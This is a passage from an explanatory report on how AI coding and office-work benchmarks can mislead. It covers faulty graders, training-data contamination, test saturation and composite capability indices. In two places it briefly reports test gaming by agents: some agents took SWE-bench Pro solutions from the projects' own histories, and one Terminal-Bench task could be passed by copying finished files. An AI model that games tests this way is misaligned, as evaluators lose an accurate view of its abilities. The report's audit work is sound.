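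These two experiments suggest that SWE-bench Verified has sizable grading errors in both directions. The errors could happen to nearly cancel out in one agent's overall score, but they might not for the next model. As models improve, they produce more correct work that strict tests can reject and less wrong work that weak tests can accept.

Newer benchmarks have weak tests too. *Veritas* (2026), which introduces a tool for writing graders, also audits several official ones. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for 6 of the 66 tasks accepted deliberately corrupted output that reviewers judged defective. In τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service, the graders for 33 of 146 tasks accepted an agent that nearly did the right thing, though they rejected one that did nothing. In another 24 tasks, an agent that did nothing would have passed the check on the final state of the database.

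### How to spot a grading problem from outside

If task-by-task results are available, the tasks that no model solves are the ones to check first. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. A task can also go unsolved because it is difficult, so the next step is to compare its description with the test that failed. If the test requires a name, message or value that the description doesn't give, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability.

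The way a patch fails is another clue. On flagged tasks, 90% of the failed patches broke nothing that had worked before and failed only the tests for the new behavior, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged.

The same approach works for tests with short written answers. Stanford's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* describes a statistical search for questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong. An AI model then explained what might be wrong with each question, and people reviewed it. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. For example, one grader accepted "$5" but marked "$5.00" wrong. In one comparison, correcting the faults raised DeepSeek-R1 from third-to-last place to second.

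These searches all start from failures, so none of them would find a weak test. Finding one requires looking at work that passed. The simplest check is to submit an empty or nearly empty answer and see whether it gets credit. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor had Claude Opus 4.5 compare each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task's instructions with its tests. The model gave low ratings to 15 of the 89 tasks, two of them mistakenly. It gave its lowest rating to a task that required the agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them. Finished copies of the files were in a folder the agent could see, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them.

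For office work, someone can check the grading by comparing a sample of the work that passed with the original request. This is especially important if an AI model did the grading, since the Remote Labor Index's judge model gave two newer models scores more than twice as high as people did. Most of these checks aren't possible on private benchmarks such as FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase.

### What repairs did to scores and rankings

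Terminal-Bench provides the clearest comparison, because the same agents took the test before and after the repairs. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, although people had spent about three hours reviewing each task before release. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and tests didn't match. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a website or a software package, had changed since release. In 29%, the computer set-up was at fault, for instance with too little memory to run a correct solution.

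The Terminal-Bench team accepted the findings and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, and these tasks accounted for almost two thirds of the total change on the repaired tasks. The two weakest of the 19 agents scored slightly lower than before, probably because most of the repaired tasks were still too hard for them and some repairs made the tests stricter.

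| Change to the test | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired (Buchanan and colleagues) | Up to 12.1 points higher | Moves of up to three places among 19 agents |
| SWE-bench Verified with looser tests (Aggarwal and Hu) | 6.6 to 12 points higher, as an upper limit | 28 of 30 agents move, by up to ten places |
| SWE-bench Verified with stronger tests (Yu and colleagues) | 14.6 points lower on average | All 30 agents move |

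The large changes in ranking on SWE-bench Verified are less dramatic than they look, because the leading agents had similar scores. Only 12 tasks separated first place from fifth before Yu and colleagues changed the tests. Terminal-Bench's 19 agents covered a wider range of ability, and their order changed little after the repairs (rank correlation 0.958). Faulty grading is therefore more likely to reverse the order of two models with similar scores than to make a weak model look like a leading one.

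Repairs can also change how hard a test is. Dan and colleagues mostly corrected SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions and left its hidden tests almost entirely unchanged. They argue that loosening a test to fit a bad description would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then tried to solve each task from the corrected description alone. The team kept a correction only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

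In one repaired task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application had no readable name, the old instructions led agents to report "Sample.app" instead of the "Sample" that the test expected. No system the researchers had tried could solve the task. After they changed the instructions to say that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

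Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the repaired version, which suggests that bad tasks, rather than weak models, caused many of the earlier failures. But the rise from July's 80.3% doesn't show how much the repairs alone raised scores, because Opus 5 is a newer model, the makers removed 89 tasks, and some descriptions now state details that agents previously had to work out. Models may also remember the original fixes, which are still public.

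A benchmark maintainer who replied to jonathanpgabor's audit objected that frequent repairs make it harder to compare results over time, which is one of the main reasons for having a benchmark. Developers withdraw old models, and rerunning the remaining ones is slow and expensive. The alternative is to leave known faults in the test so that scores stay comparable. Publishing each repair under a new version number is a reasonable compromise, but it helps only readers who check the version. Someone who compared an old model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a new model's score on 2.1 could mistake an increase of as much as 12 points due to repairs for progress in AI.

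## Checking whether the model had seen the answers

Even perfect grading can't make a score meaningful if the model already had the answers. People use the term contamination loosely, for four different situations:

- The training data include the tasks themselves, with their reference solutions.
- The training data include close copies or discussions of the tasks, such as release notes that describe a bug fix.
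- The developer trains the model on many other tasks of the same type.
- The model finds answers during the test, on the web or in files within its reach.

Training on the tasks or copies of them, or finding answers during the test, makes scores inaccurate because they rise without any gain in skill. Training on discussions of a task is a less clear case. For example, one Django task in SWE-bench Verified has hidden tests for a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's reasoning during the task mentioned that Django had added this option in about version 4.1. Knowing Django's history is useful to a programmer, but here it provided part of the answer.

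Training on other tasks of the same type is harder to classify. People also learn by practicing, and a model that gets better at repairing unfamiliar bugs has improved at repairing bugs. Practice tasks are easy to get. *SWE-rebench* (2025) offers more than 21,000 for training, collected automatically from GitHub. Developers can screen copies of benchmark tasks out of the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such screening leaves in tasks that merely resemble the test.

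One objection to training on benchmark-like tasks is that it distorts comparisons. If one developer trains heavily on bug repairs and another doesn't, the first will score higher on SWE-bench even if its model is no better at anything else. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among small open models. One DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval exercises with more tests, but only 26.3% of the easy problems from recent programming contests. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because Gemini Pro and an early Claude model did worse than the DeepSeek model on HumanEval+ and considerably better on the contest problems. The DeepSeek model's training may have included similar exercises or HumanEval itself, but the comparison doesn't show which.

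Office tasks raise the same problem. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience with business tasks, warns that if the practice tasks show the procedure needed in the test, an agent may simply reuse a template. A high score after such practice accurately measures performance on the test's tasks but is weak evidence of ability in other work.

### OpenAI's recall experiment

In early 2026, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to generate the questions. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had up to 15 turns to elicit what the tested model could recall. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions, and could write the opening words of the tested model's reply.

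After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong." GPT-5 used the earlier replies to choose its next question. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong cases it published.

The clearest published case involves the Django task about usernames that end in a line break. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task's ID, and Gemini replied with details from the task description and the complete fix, including the correct line numbers.

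For another Django task, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task ID and a hint that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and reproduced the condition that the fix had added. That condition also covers a missing password, which the hint didn't mention, so GPT-5.2 is less likely to have guessed it.

When asked about a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. OpenAI counts this as strong contamination, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had seen the fix, because the fix deleted the quoted lines. Opus could have learned them from any earlier copy of Astropy.

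OpenAI also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly for this reason, before it found the faulty tasks.

The experiment shows that all three models had seen material from at least some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model recalled or compare scores on recalled and unrecalled tasks, so nobody can calculate from the experiment how much contamination raised a model's score.

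### What recall does and doesn't prove

A simpler test of recall is to give the model part of a task and check what it adds. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and checked whether their continuations contained the correct answer. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each SWE-bench Verified task a little at a time. They found that every model tested showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details from the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

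The 65% probably overstates the problem, because it includes tasks for which a model recalled only the affected file or function. A model can do that just from being familiar with a popular project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark. Familiarity with the project is a much weaker explanation when a model recalls the fix itself.

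A model can also fail a recall test and still have seen the material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined how well models remembered MMLU, a general-knowledge test. DeepSeek-R1 could partly reconstruct many of the questions but reproduced none word for word.

Another approach is to compare a model's finished work with the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build whole programs from a specification. It splits the code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words or symbols) and calculates the share of the agent's runs that also appear in the original program. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. That much overlap in a long program is hard to attribute to chance. The method is less useful for a two-line repair, which two programmers might easily write the same way.

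Even proven exposure may have little effect on a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which researchers inserted test questions into a model's training data a known number of times. A single copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. The questions were short and the model was fairly small, so the figures won't carry over directly to coding agents. But repetition probably matters for coding agents too, and the popular projects in SWE-bench have many copies online.

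### Comparing tasks from before and after the training cut-off

A model can't have memorized a task that didn't exist when its training data ended. Researchers therefore compare scores on tasks from before and after this date, the training cut-off. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) did this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on programming and mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench extends this approach by continually adding dated problems from programming contests.

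In one early result, a DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, a contest website, and almost none of the September ones. Jain and colleagues found no comparable fall for several other models, or on problems from a second website, AtCoder. A general rise in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, and DeepSeek had probably trained the model on the older LeetCode problems.

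In most cases, it is less clear whether the model had seen the answers. *ChainSWE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 65.9% on bugs reported more than four years before a model's release, and 46.7% on bugs from the year before release. The older bugs had more time to enter the training data, but they may also have been easier.

Zhang and Stadie tried to separate these explanations for a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended around October 2023. They used 207 LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before the cut-off and 194 from the 160 days after it. For comparison, they used two models with cut-offs later than all of these problems. Those models could have seen the problems in both groups, so a change in their scores should mostly reflect a change in difficulty. The calculation is

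excess fall = (GPT-4o before − GPT-4o after) − (comparison models before − comparison models after)

For example, if GPT-4o's score fell by 15 points and the comparison models' scores fell by 6, harder problems would explain 6 points of GPT-4o's drop, and exposure to the answers would explain the other 9.

The published excess fall was 9.0 points. When Zhang and Stadie compared only problems with the same difficulty label, the excess was 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 16.6. A different mix of easy and hard problems therefore explains almost none of it. If exposure caused all 9 points, GPT-4o gained the equivalent of about 19 correct answers on the 207 older problems, which would raise its score on all 401 problems by about 4.6 points.

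The same method found no clear effect for two later models, GPT-5-Mini (0.5 points) and a version of Kimi K2 (−0.2), although the margins of error were around 7 points. For GPT-5 it gave −11.9 points, which can't result from exposure that helps a model. The comparison models evidently did better on the newer problems than GPT-5 did. The method works only if the models respond to changes in difficulty in the same way.

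Similar scores on problems published before and after a model's training cut-off don't prove that the model hadn't seen the answers, either. *Test of Time* (2025) found that having an AI model reword LiveCodeBench problems, without changing their solutions, could remove the drop in scores after the cut-off. Rewritten task descriptions in other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro, could hide a drop in the same way.

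SWE-rebench applies the idea to bug repairs, with regular batches of new tasks and the same scaffold for every model. Its monthly scores show how much results can change even when a model hasn't seen the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January 2026 batch, according to AI-Radar, and 65.3% of the 57 tasks in the February batch, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. Both batches were almost certainly too recent to be in its training data. The tasks may have become easier, and scores from batches this small can vary a lot by chance. The testers also replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text and removed worked demonstrations, as AI Productivity reported.

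### Changing a task without making it harder

Chen and colleagues tested for memorization by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the lines near the bug without changing what they did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, and they graded its fixes with the original tests.

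| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points |

Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its drop in score isn't directly comparable with the others. For the other three models, the new names had the largest effect, while rewording the bug reports lowered scores by at most 2 points. The agents' extra effort went mostly into finding the right code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

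The disguise could have lowered the score just by making the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports the memorization explanation. But the same proportional fall as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and a drop that small could be missed by chance.

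Some of the fall on SWE-bench Verified comes from removing a fair advantage, since knowing Django's names helps in real Django work. An experienced Django programmer would also slow down if every familiar name changed. But a model may still recognize some disguised tasks. The falls are therefore only a rough guide to the effect of contamination.

### Marker strings and private tasks

Benchmark designers can also try to prevent exposure, for example by putting a marker string (a unique sequence of random characters) in every benchmark file. Developers can then search their training data for the marker and remove those files. If a model can reproduce the marker, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, but if it can't, that proves little. The original bug reports and fixes on GitHub also have no marker, so this search would miss them. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly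 for these strings and password-protecting published tasks.

Private tasks give stronger protection, though outsiders can't check them for faults. They can also leak, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer the tasks. Keeping tasks private also doesn't stop a developer from training on tasks of the same type.

### Answers found during the test

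Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026 because some agents had taken solutions to the tasks from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder. After the company replaced it with another test, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new test has different tasks, so the change in ranking doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

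Copying didn't inflate every reported score. When the Center for AI Safety reran the benchmark with outside sources of solutions blocked, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with the 51.6% that Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the reported 53.4%.

Office-work tests need a different check, because web research is often part of the job. When Brand and Burnham reviewed three of them in February 2026, their exposure varied widely:

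| Test | Public tasks | Web access |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 of 1,320 | Yes |
| APEX-Agents | All 480 | No |
| Remote Labor Index | 10 of 240 | Yes |

The scores in OpenAI's first GDPval experiment came from the 220 public tasks, so the 1,100 private tasks give less protection than they seem to. The public tasks were new to the models of 2025, but later models may have trained on them. APEX-Agents stops agents from looking up answers online, but it doesn't prevent exposure to the answers in training. Memorizing an answer probably helps less on these tests than on a bug repair, since a client report has many acceptable versions. However, a model trained on a grading rubric could include the points that earn credit.

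Nearly all the tasks in the Remote Labor Index are private, but they come from real freelance jobs, and some of the finished work is online. The evaluators block the known web addresses, but copies may exist elsewhere. Brand and Burnham expect the overall effect to be fairly small.

GDPval depends more on the web, because over half of its tasks involve research. Web access also gives newer models hindsight on about 11 of the 220 public tasks (5%), which are set in a period now past, such as one on the energy-market outlook for early 2025. Blocking the web wouldn't fully solve this, because a newer model may have learned the outcome in training. But even if hindsight turned all of these tasks from losses into wins, the score would rise by only 5 points. Web access can also lower scores, since two public tasks already rely on pages with access problems.

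### How much of the gains contamination can explain

Contamination has probably raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by several points. Disguising the tasks lowered scores by 6 to 11 points for the three models that took the full benchmark. *BenchChecker* (2026) instead removed the tasks it identified as contaminated. The scores of ten leading submissions fell by up to 11.8% of their value, enough to lower a score of 80% to about 71%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the largest fall was 55.9%, so an estimate for one benchmark can't be applied to another.

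If older models had also seen the answers, the improvement from old to new models is inflated less than the new models' scores are. For example, if seeing the answers adds 6 points to an old model's score and 10 points to a new one's, it explains only 4 points of the improvement.

Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview, which scored much higher than earlier models, had memorized benchmark solutions. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, describes how an AI auditor compared each patch with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the model had memorized that solution. The auditor ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. According to *Section 6* of the summary, the improvement on SWE-bench remained no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious tasks. Anthropic was auditing its own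 model, and the check could miss a memorized idea in newly written code, but the result is evidence against memorization as the main cause of the improvement.

Recent models also do well on new tasks. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 solved more than half of SWE-rebench's new tasks, whereas the best model in 2023 solved about 2% of the original SWE-bench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, and better scaffolds contributed to the rise, but a model that relied mainly on remembered fixes could not have done this well. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs fixed after the models' release than on older ones, although the newer set may have contained fewer hard bugs.

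Having seen the answers may account for a larger share of weaker models' scores. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the older tasks narrowed the gap by 11.2 points. The rest could be because the newer tasks are harder or because the model still benefited from having seen the older ones, even in disguised form.

Contamination matters most when comparing leading models, where a few points often decide the order. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have similar reported scores on SWE-bench Verified (80.9% and 79%), though these come from different scaffolds. On SWE-rebench's January tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 51.7%, while Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists Opus 4.5 at 43.8%. The gap is only about four tasks, so it needs confirmation on later batches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting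 AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see whether a model's lead depends on tasks it may have seen.

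## Checking whether the test still separates strong models

A test with sound grading and no leaked answers can still be too easy to show how the latest models differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Cognition's SWE-2 scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but on the harder version 4.0 it scored about 31 points lower.

A test is saturated when top models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Krakauer measures saturation by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time, and treats scores above 90% as the range where a test can no longer tell them apart.

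### Why a point near the top is worth more

Researchers often describe the relation between ability and score with a logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR fits to task length. In its simplest form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

where e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, and further units raise it to 88%, 95% and 98%. The same improvement is therefore worth 23 points in the middle of the curve but only 3 points near the top.

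When scores are close to 100%, it helps to compare failure rates instead of success rates. A model that improves from 95% to 98% fails less than half as often, which could matter a great deal to someone who has to check its work.

Small gaps are also harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the two models' errors are independent. If the models score 95% and 98%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the test can't reliably detect the 3-point improvement. If they score 50% and 73%, the margin is about 13 points, well below the 23-point gap.

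### Grading faults lower the ceiling

The simple curve rises towards 100%, but scores may level off earlier on a test that rejects some correct work. Krakauer fitted curves to the record scores on two older tests, and they leveled off at 94% for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 92% for GPQA Diamond. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven and eight record scores. A similar curve for HumanEval leveled off at 104%, an impossible score.

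When faulty tests cap the attainable score below 100%, progress can look slower than it is. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. If 100% was attainable, the logistic curve puts that rise at about 0.35 units of ability. If faulty tests capped the score at 83.6%, as OpenAI's audit implied, the best models went from about 90% to 97% of the attainable score, a gain of about 1.25 units, or more than three times as much.

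The cap also reduces how much scores should rise as models improve. From 80.9%, one more unit of ability would add 11 points without a cap, but less than 2 points with a cap of 83.6%. The slowdown in scores was therefore poor evidence that models had stopped improving. Later models did exceed the cap, though not necessarily because they were better at programming.

### The life of a test

Designers want a new test to last, so they often choose tasks that current models fail. Suppose the best model gains two units of ability every year, and designers release test B in year 2 because test A is becoming too easy.

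| Year | Ability of the best model | Score on test A (difficulty 0) | Score on test B (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 5 | 99% | 73% |
| 5 | 7 | 99.9% | 95% |

Although the models improve at a constant rate, the best score on test A rises by 46 points in the second year and by only 4 in the fourth. If test B had existed from the start, its scores would have shown almost no progress for two years and then a sudden leap. Someone who read about test A in year 2 and test B in year 3 would see the best score fall from 73% to 27%, even though the models had improved.

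The best score on the Remote Labor Index has just moved through the early part of this curve, rising from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, and then to the 41.3% that Anthropic reported in November. Progress became more than four times as fast in points per month, but only about 1.5 times as fast in units on the logistic curve. Even 1.5 may be too high, because the set-up changed and it is unclear who graded the latest work.

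Scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. These scores span the middle of the curve, where a given gain in ability changes the score most. If the whole rise reflects ability, the gain is about 2.6 log-odds units. The same gain would raise a score of 1% to only 12%, and a score of 80.3% to 98%.

Choosing tasks that models fail can also make scores rise early on without any improvement in the models. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 tasks on a model that has a 50% chance of solving each of 400 tasks and no chance of solving the other 600. The designer keeps the roughly 800 tasks that the model fails. The model still has a 50% chance on about 200 of these, so it will score about 12.5% on the new test instead of zero.

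A test can stop being useful within months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro only from February to July 2026. The repaired version left little room to measure stronger models from the start, because Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Replacing a test interrupts the record, because nobody can directly compare a score on the old test with a score on the new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed joining many tests on a single scale. Epoch AI uses a version of their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The equation is the logistic curve with one addition:

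score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

None of these values is known in advance, but models scored on more than one test let us compare those tests. Suppose two tests, P and Q, both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 73% on P and 27% on Q. X's capability is then one unit above P's difficulty and one unit below Q's, so Q is two units harder than P. If model Y scores 50% on P and model Z scores 50% on Q, Z is two units more capable than Y, even though they have no test in common.

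Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives a later total of 41 benchmarks.

As with Elo ratings, the equation determines only relative positions. Epoch AI therefore chose two scores to set the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

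| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 157 |

The value for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The other values come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue. Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two issues, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

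Using the new method, Bogaart and colleagues also estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of those two is still quite uncertain. The probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 is 99%. Both estimates assume that the equation describes the models well.

The equation can also show which tests still separate the leaders. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two tests the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For GPT-5 on ARC-AGI, the exponent is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. The same calculation gives these expected scores at the ECI levels of newer models:

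| Test | ECI 150 (GPT-5) | ECI 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | ECI 174 (Fable 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 72% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| WeirdML | 59% | 87% | 91% |

The five-point ECI gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 corresponds to only half a percentage point on ARC-AGI but about four percentage points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI separated models better when they were near its difficulty, but it does so over a narrower range of ability. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

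However, a benchmark with a shallow slope needs more questions to be precise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on this trade-off, points out that spreading a fixed number of questions over a wide range of difficulty leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisy.

Some evidence suggests that the combined scale captures more than its individual tests do. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median was 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. This supports using the scale to summarize results, but it doesn't settle whether the scale reflects a single underlying ability.

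### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines tests more simply, by taking a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index.

| Category | Components and weights |
|---|---|
| Office work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
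| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

GDP.pdf tests work with long professional documents, and CritPt consists of physics research problems. AA-Omniscience rewards stating correct facts and avoiding false ones, and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 difficult academic questions.

Half the index is coding or office work, so a model that gained 20 points on every coding and office-work test and nothing elsewhere would gain 10 points on the index. The share rises to 65% if we count Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents do scientific tasks through a terminal. A higher index therefore doesn't independently confirm that gains in coding and office work extend to other abilities. Readers can check this by looking at the science and general scores separately.

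A weighted average also doesn't correct for saturation. If all the leading models scored between 95% and 98% on a test with a 10% weight, that test could contribute at most 0.3 points to the gap between any two of them. Artificial Analysis keeps the index useful by replacing its tests or making them harder. For example, it uses only a hard subset of CritPt, 40 of the 70 problems. But each change makes new index values harder to compare with old ones.

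AA-Briefcase reports an Elo rating, which has no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50% and adds 7.5 points to the index. Artificial Analysis may change the 500 and 2,000 as models improve, which would change a model's index value even if the model stayed the same. The test also has only 91 tasks from four business scenarios, so 15% of the index depends on a narrow sample of office work.

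Artificial Analysis' index is better for comparing current models, because it gives them the same tests under the same conditions. The ECI is better for comparing models released years apart, but it has to combine scores from different sources and set-ups.

### Units, missing scores and the choice of tests

Only differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful, and even these depend on the assumption that every test follows a logistic curve. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, and it scores 150 on the current scale because Epoch AI chose that number. A score of 174 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 16% more capable than one at 150.

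The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this assumption determines the size of the gaps between models, because other curves could fit the scores about as well and give different gaps. The essay concedes that this would change the details more than the overall picture. Its larger objection is that designers keep choosing tests to suit the latest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the speed of progress. When new tests cover a narrower or wider range of ability than the old ones, the equation can correct for this only if every test's curve has the same basic shape.

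This objection is strongest against claims that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement among leading models almost doubled after about April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The ECI is therefore better evidence that models are improving than it is of their exact rate of improvement.

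The same progress can look linear in ECI points and steeply exponential in METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long.

Missing scores add more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues had only 19% of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some came from developers, who may publish only favorable results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores outside that range are little help in estimating the model's capability. Ho and colleagues also think they somewhat overestimate how hard new tests are, because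 few models do well on them.

Perfect scores are a problem too, because on a logistic curve only an infinitely capable model would score 100%. Epoch AI counts these scores as 99.9%, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes the index for depending on this choice. On ARC-AGI's curve, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI about 33 points above the test's difficulty, compared with about 22 points for a score of 99%. The effect on a model's final ECI would be smaller, because the fit also uses its other scores. Saturated tests can therefore still cause problems in an index that includes harder tests.

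The choice of tests affects any combined score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

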